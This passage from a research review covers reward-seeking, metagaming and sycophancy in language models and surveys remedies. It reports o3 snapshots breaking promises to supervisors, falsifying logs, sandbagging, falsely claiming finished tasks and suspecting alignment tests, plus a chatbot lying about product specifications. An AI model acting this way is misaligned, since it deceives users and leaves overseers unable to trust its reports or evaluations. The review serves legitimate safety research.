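Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, taken from reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's preference for the grader over every other party grew between the first snapshot and the last. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. The model's preferences among the other parties changed much less. If later snapshots had just learned the documents better, or become more obedient to authority in general, those preferences should have grown too.

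The researchers also tested the honesty of the first and last snapshots. One copy of each learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a particular tool, which it needed to finish the job.

| o3 snapshot | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
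|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log odds. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The late snapshot broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the 87% doesn't show that a bad grader corrupted it. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A policy that follows its grader can therefore become much more honest when it believes that the grader rewards honesty, though its honesty may disappear if that belief changes.

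Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The table gives the average grader gap for comprehensions on short Python tasks.

| Model | Original version | Version trained to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents didn't mention the cheating methods the models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest a broader tendency to satisfy graders. Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b took to reward hacking more strongly than Kimi did. The comparison between the two models is rough, because documents about OpenAI's graders and leadership may have less effect on a model from another company.

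The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The snapshots had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 would behave. Small gaps are also hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results, so a gap near zero in a new model could just mean that the training on the documents hadn't worked.

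### Reasoning about the score

Models that write out their reasoning sometimes discuss how they will be scored. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, call this "metagaming", a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. They define it as reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario in the prompt. The reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about how the scoring works or doesn't act on its conclusions.

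o3 metagamed more often as the same capabilities training progressed, both on engineering tasks and on tests of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). A narrower measure, how often the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment tests and stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. The model wasn't metagaming more just because it was writing more, since in one scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming increased steadily while its reasoning stayed about the same length.

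Later training raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compare the model at the end of capabilities training with the released model on three alignment tests. For two of those tests, they also report how often the model misbehaved.

| Test | Metagaming, before → after | Misbehaviour, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not reported |
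| Deliberately doing badly on a test to avoid a consequence | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The last row could mean that the model had learned to behave well for good reasons, or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about scoring. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which.

Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use than in the tests in the table, partly because the tests put the model in situations where its goals conflict. In the post, which OpenAI also published, the researchers report confirmed cases in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, the company's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies in a separate sample. The two figures come from different models and count different things.

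A model can reason more about scores without behaving worse. One test tempted o3 to give a safety board false answers. As training went on, the model considered more and more ideas about what the scenario rewarded, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

Written reasoning also leaves out some of what a model does. When Højmark and colleagues put information about graders in the prompt, two o3 snapshots wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Their shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), cites a related Anthropic finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. But a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

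### Whether the transcripts are over-read

Critics of the work on metagaming object that the concept depends on what the prompt's writer intended. One writer may regard grading as outside the task, while another expects the model to consider what would count as a good answer. Their prompts could be almost identical, so the model can't tell which kind it has received without reasoning about who wrote it and why, which may itself count as metagaming.

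Critics point to a transcript in which o3 was asked whether a piece of text was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The transcript contains long speculation about where the question came from and what answer its author would consider correct. They argue that the question is so ambiguous that a careful human reader would speculate in the same way.

This is a good objection to borderline cases like that one, and it makes the exact rates of metagaming less meaningful. It is less convincing when a model speculates about a hidden check that the task never mentions and asks whether the check would penalise it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are cautious about motives. They write that they couldn't tell directly from o3's reasoning why it misbehaved, and they found no sign that it had adopted a malicious persona.

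The objection doesn't affect the experiments with opposite beliefs, because they compare models' behaviour and nobody has to interpret a transcript. Some critics accept those results but doubt that they describe everyday use. When a user complains about a chatbot's stock phrases, the chatbot may explain why they are annoying and then use them again. A policy pursuing approval would stop using them, so this looks more like a habit left over from training. One model could show both kinds of behaviour, pursuing a score mainly in tasks that resemble its training.

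### Is pleasing a grader sycophancy?

Most of the behaviour in these experiments isn't sycophancy in the usual sense. A program that checks code has no opinion to flatter, and using double quotation marks to satisfy it doesn't make the code worse. A model that breaks a promise is being dishonest, but it isn't telling anyone what they want to hear. Marks and colleagues' broader definition covers these cases, but it would also cover a model that tells a user the truth because the user likes candour.

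Pursuing a grader's approval can even make a model ignore the user. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected for illustration, a user asked the late o3 snapshot for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Reward-seeking is one possible cause of sycophancy. It leads a policy to agree with a mistaken user only when the policy predicts that the grader will reward agreement.

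### Accuracy about the grader and willingness to follow it

Two changes could make such a policy more sycophantic. It could become more accurate about what the grader rewards, or more willing to act on what it believes. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows that they have different effects. Take a set of questions on which the user is mistaken and the policy knows the truth. Let g be the share on which the grader rewards agreeing with the user, and q the probability that the policy is right about which answer the grader rewards. The policy gives the answer it believes the grader wants on a fraction s of questions, and otherwise tells the truth. Then

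rate of agreement = s × [gq + (1 − g)(1 − q)].

Suppose s is 0.8 and the policy's accuracy q rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

| Share of questions on which the grader rewards agreement (g) | Agreement at q = 0.6 | Agreement at q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 38% | 30% |
| 65% | 42% | 50% |

Greater accuracy increases sycophancy overall only if the grader rewards agreement on more than half of the questions. Even when the overall rate does not rise, sycophancy can increase on some questions. In the first row, agreement rises from 48% to 72% on the questions where the grader rewards it and falls from 32% to 8% on the rest. Making the policy more willing to follow the grader (a higher s) increases agreement in both rows, but only because this policy is otherwise honest. A policy that agreed with users out of habit could become less sycophantic if it gave more weight to a grader that rewarded correction.

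The o3 experiments are evidence about s, because they show that reinforcement learning made the model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. They can't show what happens when those beliefs become more accurate, because the researchers deliberately made them false. The metagaming rates don't measure accuracy either, since they include wrong guesses. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to correct a model's mistakes about its grader, but they didn't test this.

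Their method could test the link with sycophancy more directly. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders reward agreeing with users and another that graders reward correcting them, then count how often each copy tells a mistaken user that they are right. A large difference would show that the model's sycophancy depends on its beliefs about the grader. If both copies agreed equally often, and other tests confirmed that they had learned the beliefs, habit or deference to the user would be a better explanation.

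## Keeping the rater's belief out of the reward

If a policy learns to give whatever answer scores highly, developers can try to avoid rewarding it for agreeing with a mistaken person. They can hide information from the rater or the policy, correct the reward model, or base the reward on something other than a person's opinion. A good remedy should keep working as the policy gets better at inferring what people think, and it shouldn't penalize the policy for agreeing with someone who is right.

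### Hiding information from the rater or the policy

Rater blinding can mean three different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Premise it attacks | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| The rater doesn't see the user's opinion | The reward follows beliefs, here the user's | The rater can't judge whether the reply deals with the user's actual mistake |
| The rater is someone other than the user | The reward follows beliefs, here those that user and rater share | The rater knows less about what the user needed |
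| The policy has no information about who rates it | The policy can tell what the rater believes | Little, unless the rater is the user, in which case the policy can't personalise its replies |

A rater who sees only the question "What is 18 − 12?" has no reason to favour 5. But the reply may reveal the user's opinion, for example by opening with "You're right", so the developer would have to edit replies as well as prompts. The wording of a question can also reveal an opinion the user hasn't stated, as when someone asks why experts lie about climate change.

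Hiding the user's opinion also leaves the rater's own beliefs in place, so a policy can still earn reward by repeating mistakes that many raters make. Other biases don't depend on anyone's opinion. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that sustained strain may change what raters reward, whatever the user believes.

Developers already commonly use raters who aren't the users, such as the contractors who rated replies for InstructGPT. Shapira and colleagues, who worked out when training on a reward amplifies agreement, expect this to reduce sycophancy. But it won't help if raters prefer the reply that seems kinder to the user. To test it properly, researchers would have users and strangers rate the same replies, then train a policy on each set of ratings.

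Withholding information about the rater should keep a policy from targeting susceptible users, the behavior Williams and colleagues observed. It wouldn't stop the policy from learning its raters' average opinion from the scores. A policy can also learn about its graders from other sources, as o3 did from invented documents.

So far, all three arrangements seem to be only proposed remedies for sycophancy. No published experiment appears to have compared otherwise identical policies trained with and without them.

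### A reward that ignores the stated belief

Instead of hiding the user's belief, developers can require that it make no difference to the reward. Let x_b be a question x with a statement that the user believes b. A reward r is belief-independent if

r(x_b, y) = r(x_c, y)

for every response y and any two beliefs b and c, where "no stated belief" also counts as a case. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't affect training, so in practice only the differences between responses have to stay the same.

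Under a belief-independent reward, the answer 6 scores the same whether the user believes 5 or 6. The policy therefore can't increase its reward by inferring the user's belief more accurately, and it isn't penalised for agreeing with a user who is right. But such a reward can still be incorrect. If raters think the answer is 5, a reward that always favours 5 is also belief-independent.

A belief-independent reward also doesn't remove the deference a model already had. Ideal training with this reward adds the same amount to the right answer's log-odds lead whether or not the user has stated a belief. It therefore changes firmness (the lead before any suggestion) but not push (how much a suggestion reduces the lead).

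For example, if the right answer scores one point more and the strength of optimisation k is 5, training increases a lead of 2 to 7. A suggestion with a push of 3 then reduces the lead to 4, so with two possible answers the model is right 98% of the time, compared with 27% before training. Real training can also change the push, because what a model learns from one prompt affects its replies to others.

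Strict belief independence would also make replies less helpful. Explaining a particular subtraction mistake helps a user more if they made that mistake. Developers would probably want to apply the condition only to a reply's conclusion and let the explanation depend on the user.

### Comparing answers with and without the opinion

Asking a model the same question with and without the user's opinion can show whether the opinion changed the answer. In an example from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), the user asks whether the writer of a forum post was wrong not to tip when collecting food. Without the user's opinion, the model answered no in 14 of 15 samples. When the user added that they thought the writer was in the wrong, it answered yes in 4 of 5. A grader who saw only one of the yes answers couldn't tell that the user's opinion had produced it.

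Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built this comparison into a reward. They turned the constitution for Claude, Anthropic's public statement of how the model should behave, into 329 scoring criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. An AI judge scores each response on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. To score sycophancy, the judge sees new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the substance differs. If the model would have agreed anyway, the judge doesn't count its agreement as sycophancy.

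The researchers set the initial weights by having the models rank responses with the constitution as a guide, then fitting the weights to those rankings. The fitted reward favoured sycophancy, although the constitution opposes it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight could avoid human raters' biases, but it did not do so here.

Gaebler and colleagues then gave sycophancy a negative weight. They picked the highest-scoring response to each prompt and fine-tuned three open models of 12 to 20 billion parameters on those responses. The models became substantially less sensitive to users' opinions, including on topics left out of training, but some sensitivity remained.

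This method should keep working when a policy models users better, as long as the judge detects the change in the answer. The judge could miss a slight change of emphasis. The comparison also removes only the stated opinion, so other clues to the user's views, such as a stored profile, could slant both answers in the same way. And if a physician's opinion gives the model a good reason to change its answer, the comparison still penalizes the change.

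*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) also bases its reward on the model's own answers instead of a rater's belief. It samples a group of answers and scores them with the Bayesian truth serum, a method from survey research that favours answers more common than respondents predict. One risk is that the user's opinion sways the whole group.

### Causal reward models

Other researchers change how the reward model learns. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025, a different team from the one that studied users' claims of expertise) aim for a reward that is "counterfactually invariant" to a feature Z that shouldn't affect it, such as a response's length. This means that a response would get the same score if Z had been different. When Z is the user's stated belief, counterfactual invariance is the same as belief independence.

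It is hard to produce a version of a response that differs only in length, so the researchers enforce a weaker condition. They require the scores to have the same distribution for every value of Z, and minimise

the usual Bradley–Terry loss + λ × (differences between the score distributions for different values of Z),

where λ sets the weight of the second term. They measure the differences with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy.

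Wang and colleagues point out that every invariant reward meets this condition, but so do some rewards that aren't invariant. A sycophantic reward can too. Suppose half of users believe the answer is 5 and half believe it is 6, and each group gets 5 in half of its replies and 6 in the other half. A reward of 1 for matching the user's belief and 0 for contradicting it has the same distribution in both groups, so the extra term is zero, even though the reward depends entirely on whether the reply matches the user's belief.

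Developers could instead let Z be whether the reply agrees with the user. The extra term would then penalize the sycophantic reward, but it would also penalize an honest one. If users are right 80% of the time, 80% of the agreeing replies are true, compared with 20% of the others. A reward that perfectly tracked truth would therefore have different distributions in the two groups, and the extra term would push the reward model to undervalue justified agreement.

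The paper's experiment on sycophancy has a similar problem. The researchers took 1,727 questions in which the user tentatively suggests an answer, and added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of cases and to the rejected response in the other 20%. They then trained policies with three versions of the reward model and sampled 50 replies to each test question.

| Reward model | Questions on which all 50 replies contained the phrase |
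|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% |
| Same score distribution required overall | 63% |
| Same score distribution required separately among preferred and rejected responses | 20% |

However, the user's suggestion was always correct in the experiment, so when the method stopped the policy from using a stock phrase of agreement, it removed justified agreement. The experiment doesn't show whether the policy would correct a mistaken user.

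The version that worked best here had mixed results in another test. The researchers used it to train models to classify reviews as positive or negative, after tying positive reviews in the training data to particular topics. Replacing the ordinary reward model with this version raised accuracy from about 70% to 98% on restaurant reviews but lowered it from about 74% to 59% on film reviews.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds artificial pairs to the training data instead. In some pairs, the responses differ in a quality that should matter, such as factual accuracy. In others, the responses differ mainly in superficial ways, and the pair is labeled a tie. A tie means each response should win half the time, which requires equal scores under the Bradley–Terry formula. The method targets features such as length and formatting. To adapt it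 to sycophancy, developers could label two replies a tie if both give the right answer but only one flatters the user.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) strengthens the link between the reward and what the prompt asks for, rather than weakening the link with irrelevant features. It does this by measuring how well the prompt's intent can be predicted from the response. This improved a 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark by 3.6%. The method might make sycophancy worse, though, because a reply that echoes the user's opinion makes the prompt easier to predict.

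### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement.

The method considers only policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the starting model does. From these, it selects the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Ordinary training produces this same policy when the reward includes the right penalty.

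The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing response by e^(−kλ), so the rate of agreement after training is

p e^(−kλ) m₁ / (p e^(−kλ) m₁ + (1 − p) m₀),

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(k·r) over the starting model's agreeing and correcting responses. This equals p when e^(−kλ) m₁ = m₀, which gives

λ = (1/k) ln(m₁ / m₀).

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training doesn't increase agreement and no penalty is necessary.

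For example, suppose the starting model tells the user who believes 5 that the answer is 5 in 10% of its replies. Every correction scores 1. Half of the agreeing replies are clumsy and score 0, and the other half are charming and score 2, so agreement and correction have the same average reward. With k = 5,

m₁ = (e⁰ + e¹⁰) / 2 ≈ 11,014 and m₀ = e⁵ ≈ 148.

Without a penalty, training raises agreement from 10% to 89% because it strongly favours the charming replies. Keeping agreement at 10% requires a penalty of ln(11,014 / 148) / 5 ≈ 0.86. Nearly all the remaining agreeing replies are charming, because the penalty is the same for both kinds. With weaker optimisation (k = 1), a penalty of 0.43 is enough, so developers who optimise harder may need a larger one.

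The penalty doesn't discourage justified agreement because it applies only to false beliefs. But someone has to identify the false beliefs in the training prompts, and a developer who can do that can often reward the right answer directly. The penalty also only prevents agreement with false beliefs from increasing, so a model that already agrees with them 75% of the time after supervised fine-tuning can continue to do so.

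The method also depends on a reliable detector of agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement can be implicit or conveyed through selective framing, and that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may exploit the detector's mistakes. A policy that reads people well may be better at pleasing them in ways the detector misses.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. It limits only the average rate of agreement, so a policy that can identify the prompts where agreement increases the reward most could agree more often on those and less often on others. The researchers have not tested either version in training.

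### Probes inside the reward model

An earlier method used a penalty of this kind without a formula for its size. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activations, using about 400 labelled examples. They then replaced the reward R with

R − λS,

where S is the probe's sycophancy score. They chose λ so that, across different responses to the same prompt, the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the original reward.

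In a test of the corrected reward, a model commented on 300 poems that the user said they liked or disliked. The model wrote up to 32 comments for each request, and the one with the highest reward was selected. As the number of comments increased, selecting with the original reward made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion, while selecting with the corrected reward made it depend less.

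When the probe was trained only on questions of opinion, it classified all agreement as sycophantic. To correct this, Papadatos and Freedman added questions about whether a film review was positive, and labelled an answer sycophantic only when both the user and the model were wrong. Whether a probe distinguishes justified agreement from sycophancy therefore depends on its training examples. The poem test can't show whether this probe made that distinction, because the test had no independent measure of which poems deserved praise.

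When Papadatos and Freedman used a smaller reward model trained only on AI-generated preferences, selecting comments with its original reward was enough to reduce sycophancy. AI ratings can therefore discourage sycophancy, though Gaebler and colleagues found that they can also favour it.

Later work makes the probe approach look less promising. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. Instead of subtracting a probe's score from the reward, they removed the direction that the probe had found from the model's internal state:

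new state = h − (p · h) p,

where h is the original state and p is the direction, scaled to length 1. This reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers. Sycophancy resisted it, and the effects were inconsistent. Fein and colleagues suggest that the features behind such biases are tangled up with signs of quality and with one another, so removing one direction may only redirect the bias.

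This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, which came from a different kind of correction and a narrower test. But Papadatos and Freedman only selected from comments an existing model had written. In reinforcement learning, a policy could develop new ways to flatter users that the probe doesn't detect.

### Waiting for the outcome

Raters may judge advice better once they know its consequences. In *RLHS*, a language model acts as a customer who asks a chatbot about products and then decides whether to buy one. When the customer rated the conversation immediately, the chatbot learned to claim falsely that televisions had the 8K resolution the customer required. Under hindsight feedback, the customer learns whether the product met the requirement before giving a rating. The prediction of this outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so exaggerating can't improve it.

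The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of chatbots trained in these two ways.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediately after the conversation, people rated the two chatbots about equally, so a thumbs-up button would hardly have distinguished them.

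Hindsight corrects some of the rater's mistakes, so the premise that raters are wrong holds less often. It doesn't penalize justified agreement, because a user whose belief was right should get a good outcome. It also reduces what a policy can gain from predicting what will make a good first impression. But it requires a predictable outcome that settles whether the advice was good, and a quarrel between friends may never have one.

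Hindsight feedback reduced sycophancy in general only slightly. On a benchmark of sycophancy about preferences, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685. Immediate feedback raised the score to 0.700, and hindsight feedback lowered it to 0.667.

Delayed signals that don't measure the user's welfare can also reward pleasing people. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) tried to make users more likely to return to Ash, a mental-health chatbot. They first compared ways of choosing replies in simulated conversations. Choosing replies only by how likely the user was to agree with the chatbot improved predicted return 95% as much as using a mixture of behavioural signals. The simulated users also wrote shorter messages, which the researchers interpret as disclosing less rather than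 feeling better.

### Rewards a program can check

When a program checks the answer, all of the weight w in the toy model is on truth. The policy earns the reward by giving the correct answer, whether that means agreeing with the user or correcting them, and predicting what the user believes doesn't help.

This works only where a program can check whether an answer is good, and only for the part of the reply that the program checks. A model can answer 6 and still tell the user that their wrong answer was brilliant. Accuracy on checkable tasks also doesn't necessarily carry over to other conversations. OLMo 3, for example, sided with users' opinions more often after the training stage that used checkable rewards.

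The program can also have faults. Shapira and colleagues regard any bias towards agreement in a checkable reward as a mistake in specifying the check. Developers can fix that mistake without changing anyone's opinion, but until they do, a policy with a better model of the program has more opportunity to exploit it.

When there is no answer key, a judge can still check whether a model's reasoning supports its conclusion. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, uses an AI judge that doesn't know the right answer. The judge rejects a response if the model argues against the user's claim but then accepts it, even when the claim is true. It passes agreement that follows from the model's reasoning, and it also passes a wrong answer if the reasoning supports it.

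Chang uses the judge to make a model retry its answers at inference time, not as a reward in training. If developers trained on the judge's verdicts, a policy could learn to write reasoning that leads to the user's answer. A policy with a better model of users could do this more often, and the judge would detect no inconsistency.

Chang also found that models can be too sceptical. Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the valid claims in the simplest part of the benchmark. A reward that only punishes agreement could make a model even more sceptical, and developers wouldn't notice unless they also tested the model with users who are right.

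## Training the policy to answer the same whatever the user believes

A belief-independent reward can increase a model's confidence in the right answer without reducing the influence of the user's opinion. Developers can instead train, prompt or edit the policy so that the opinion no longer changes its answer, though the policy could still represent exactly what the user believes. In the earlier example, the right answer had a lead of 2 and a wrong suggestion had a push of 3, so the model was right 27% of the time. Without the push, the same lead of 2 would make it right 88% of the time.

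### Opinions that carry no information

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tried to teach models that a claim's truth doesn't depend on who believes it. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as that "this movie is great" does or does not express positive sentiment. In each prompt, an invented professor agreed or disagreed with the claim, and the model had to judge it. The professor's opinion was unrelated to whether the claim was true.

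The researchers first removed the claims that a model misjudged when the prompt contained no opinion. If a model lacks the knowledge to judge a claim, the correct answers are effectively random relative to what it has learned, and training on them may teach it to guess whenever the prompt contains an opinion. A 62-billion-parameter model trained with this filter rejected nearly all false sums that a user endorsed, but it behaved erratically when trained without the filter.

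The training took little compute, from 20 minutes on 64 chips to six hours on 512, depending on the model's size. The training data contained no mathematics, yet all but the smallest model learned to reject almost all the false sums. The smallest began to agree with every one, perhaps because it had passed the filter only by guessing. But every sum in the test was false and every user endorsed it, so a model that had learned to contradict users would also have scored perfectly.

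On questions of opinion, the trained models matched the user's view only 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The training may have helped less partly because some of these questions require the model to infer which answer the user would like. But the questions also have no correct answer, and the training data contained only claims that have one.

### Copying the answer to the clean prompt

Consistency training uses the model's own behaviour as the standard. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it to four of Google's open Gemma models and to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The version that works on outputs has three steps:

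1. Give the model a question with no opinion in it (the clean prompt) and record its answer.
2. Add a sentence in which the user prefers a wrong option (the wrapped prompt).
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded answer to the wrapped prompt.

A second version works on the model's internal state. It minimises

the average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²,

where h is the state of the model in training and h₀ that of the original model. The average runs over all layers and over the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share. The idea came from a patching experiment on the smallest Gemma. When the researchers pasted the clean prompt's activations into the wrapped prompt at every layer, the model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

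The first number in each table cell is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested. The second is its accuracy on the same benchmark without suggestions.

| Model | Before | Trained on outputs | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 |
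| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 |

Both versions improved the Gemma models by roughly 10 to 15 points with little loss of accuracy. Gemini had less room to improve and gained at most 3 points. Training on the model's own current answers was important. Gemini's accuracy without suggestions fell to 66% when it was trained on answers written by the much older GPT-3.5. DPO, with the clean answer as "chosen" and the wrapped answer as "rejected", was the most effective method for the smallest Gemma but made Gemini more sycophantic.

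The two versions seem to change a model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, training on outputs made the answers to the clean and wrapped prompts more alike but moved the model's internal states for them further apart. So a model can learn to answer as if the user had given no opinion, even though its internal state still differs when the user has given one.

Perfect consistency would also make a model ignore users who are right. Suppose a question has two options, the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the user is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. If they disagree, the chance that the model is right falls to

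(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21.

A consistent model would keep its answer even when the user was right to correct it. Irpan and colleagues had users suggest only wrong answers, both in training and in the main test, so their results don't show how often the models would reject a useful correction. They do warn that the models might learn to ignore too much.

The method's effect also depends on how the model behaves before training. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first made models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on conversations in which the user's arithmetic was always right and the reply confirmed it. The models then tended to confirm wrong arithmetic too. Applying the method to activations raised sycophancy by 18.8 points on average and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. Applying it to outputs raised sycophancy by 10.0 points and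 reduced it in 7 of 20 runs, a split that could be due to chance.

Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with the earlier results to the recorded answers. Their models often validated and praised the user even on clean prompts, so consistency training taught them to do the same on wrapped prompts. In two Llama base models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average, but in the instruction-tuned versions it had almost no net effect. They advise developers to reduce sycophancy by other means before consistency training and to test the model again afterwards.

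### Imagining the opposite opinion

Someone who can't retrain a model can still change the prompt. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measure sycophancy by comparing a model's answers when the user leans one way and when the user leans the other. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score for a yes-or-no question is

S = log₁₀ (share of "yes" when the user suggests yes / share of "yes" when the user suggests no).

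A model that answers yes 80% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second scores log₁₀ 4, or about 0.6. A score of zero means the user's leaning makes no difference, and a negative score means the model's answers shift away from the user's view.

In their remedy, the model writes out five short steps. It states what the user's remark suggests, what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, what general knowledge indicates, and what it would say if it ignored the user. The fifth step is its final answer. Ten worked examples, the same for every question, show the model how to do this.

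On contested questions from debate websites, this method brought the scores of most of the six models close to zero. When users sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40, a ratio of about 25, to 0.02. Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37. Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to contradict users who sounded certain, and the method slightly strengthened that tendency, moving its score to −0.37. Telling models not to be sycophantic was much less reliable. It made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic, and it made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus more likely to disagree with the user.

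Bhalla and Gligorić also checked whether the five steps make a model ignore evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model they checked, still changed its answers when the prompt contained evidence for or against a claim. The questions have no agreed answers, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

Unlike the other remedies, this one uses the model's knowledge of the user, because the first two steps require the model to identify the user's view. A model that understands people better might carry out those steps better.

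### Weakening the parts that carry the opinion

Developers with access to a model's internals can ablate the opinion heads, but Chen and colleagues tested this only on prompts with a wrong opinion or no opinion. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) uses a "belief direction", found by comparing a model's activations on a prompt that includes an opinion with its activations on a neutrally worded version. Subtracting that direction should weaken the opinion's effect, whether or not the opinion is correct.

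Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested the side effects of such interventions. Half of their questions were ones the model had first answered wrongly, and they paired these with a suggestion of the right answer. They tried system prompts that warned only about deferring to the user, and they also tried steering in the open models. Acceptance of reliable sources fell along with deference to the user, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones).

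Their pruning experiment suggests why. Removing 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, hardly changed the models' general abilities, including learning new labels from examples in the prompt. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions, about a third of the selected weights were the same. When they repeated the original selection with fresh examples, 70–85% were the same, so the two behaviours do overlap, but only partly.

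This doesn't contradict the result for Claude Sonnet under the five-step prompt, which showed that evidence still had an effect, but not that the effect was as large as before. That check also supplied the evidence itself, while Shapira, Cheng and Orgad mostly supplied a source's verdict.

Social sycophancy needs a different intervention, because pruning for factual sycophancy had no consistent effect on it. Cheng and colleagues reduced it by steering a model's assumptions about what users want. This lowered a separate reward model's scores for the replies by about 10% at most, while steering against sycophancy directly lowered them by more than 50% at its worst. Cheng and colleagues caution, however, against shifting a model's assumptions in the same way for every user.

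### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting keeps flawed training data but changes the instructions that go with it. If the data reward agreeing with users, the developer adds an instruction to agree, then removes it after training. The model can fit the data by following the instruction, so training pushes it less toward agreeing in general.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on a small Gemma model with problems about greatest common divisors. In the training data, the user always proposed a correct solution, and the reply praised the user, confirmed the solution and then worked through the problem. A model trained on this data unchanged also confirmed wrong solutions. Adding an instruction such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training made the model less sycophantic on these problems and on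 other tasks. Most of the instructions that had this effect also slightly lowered accuracy on these problems but raised it on a related task.

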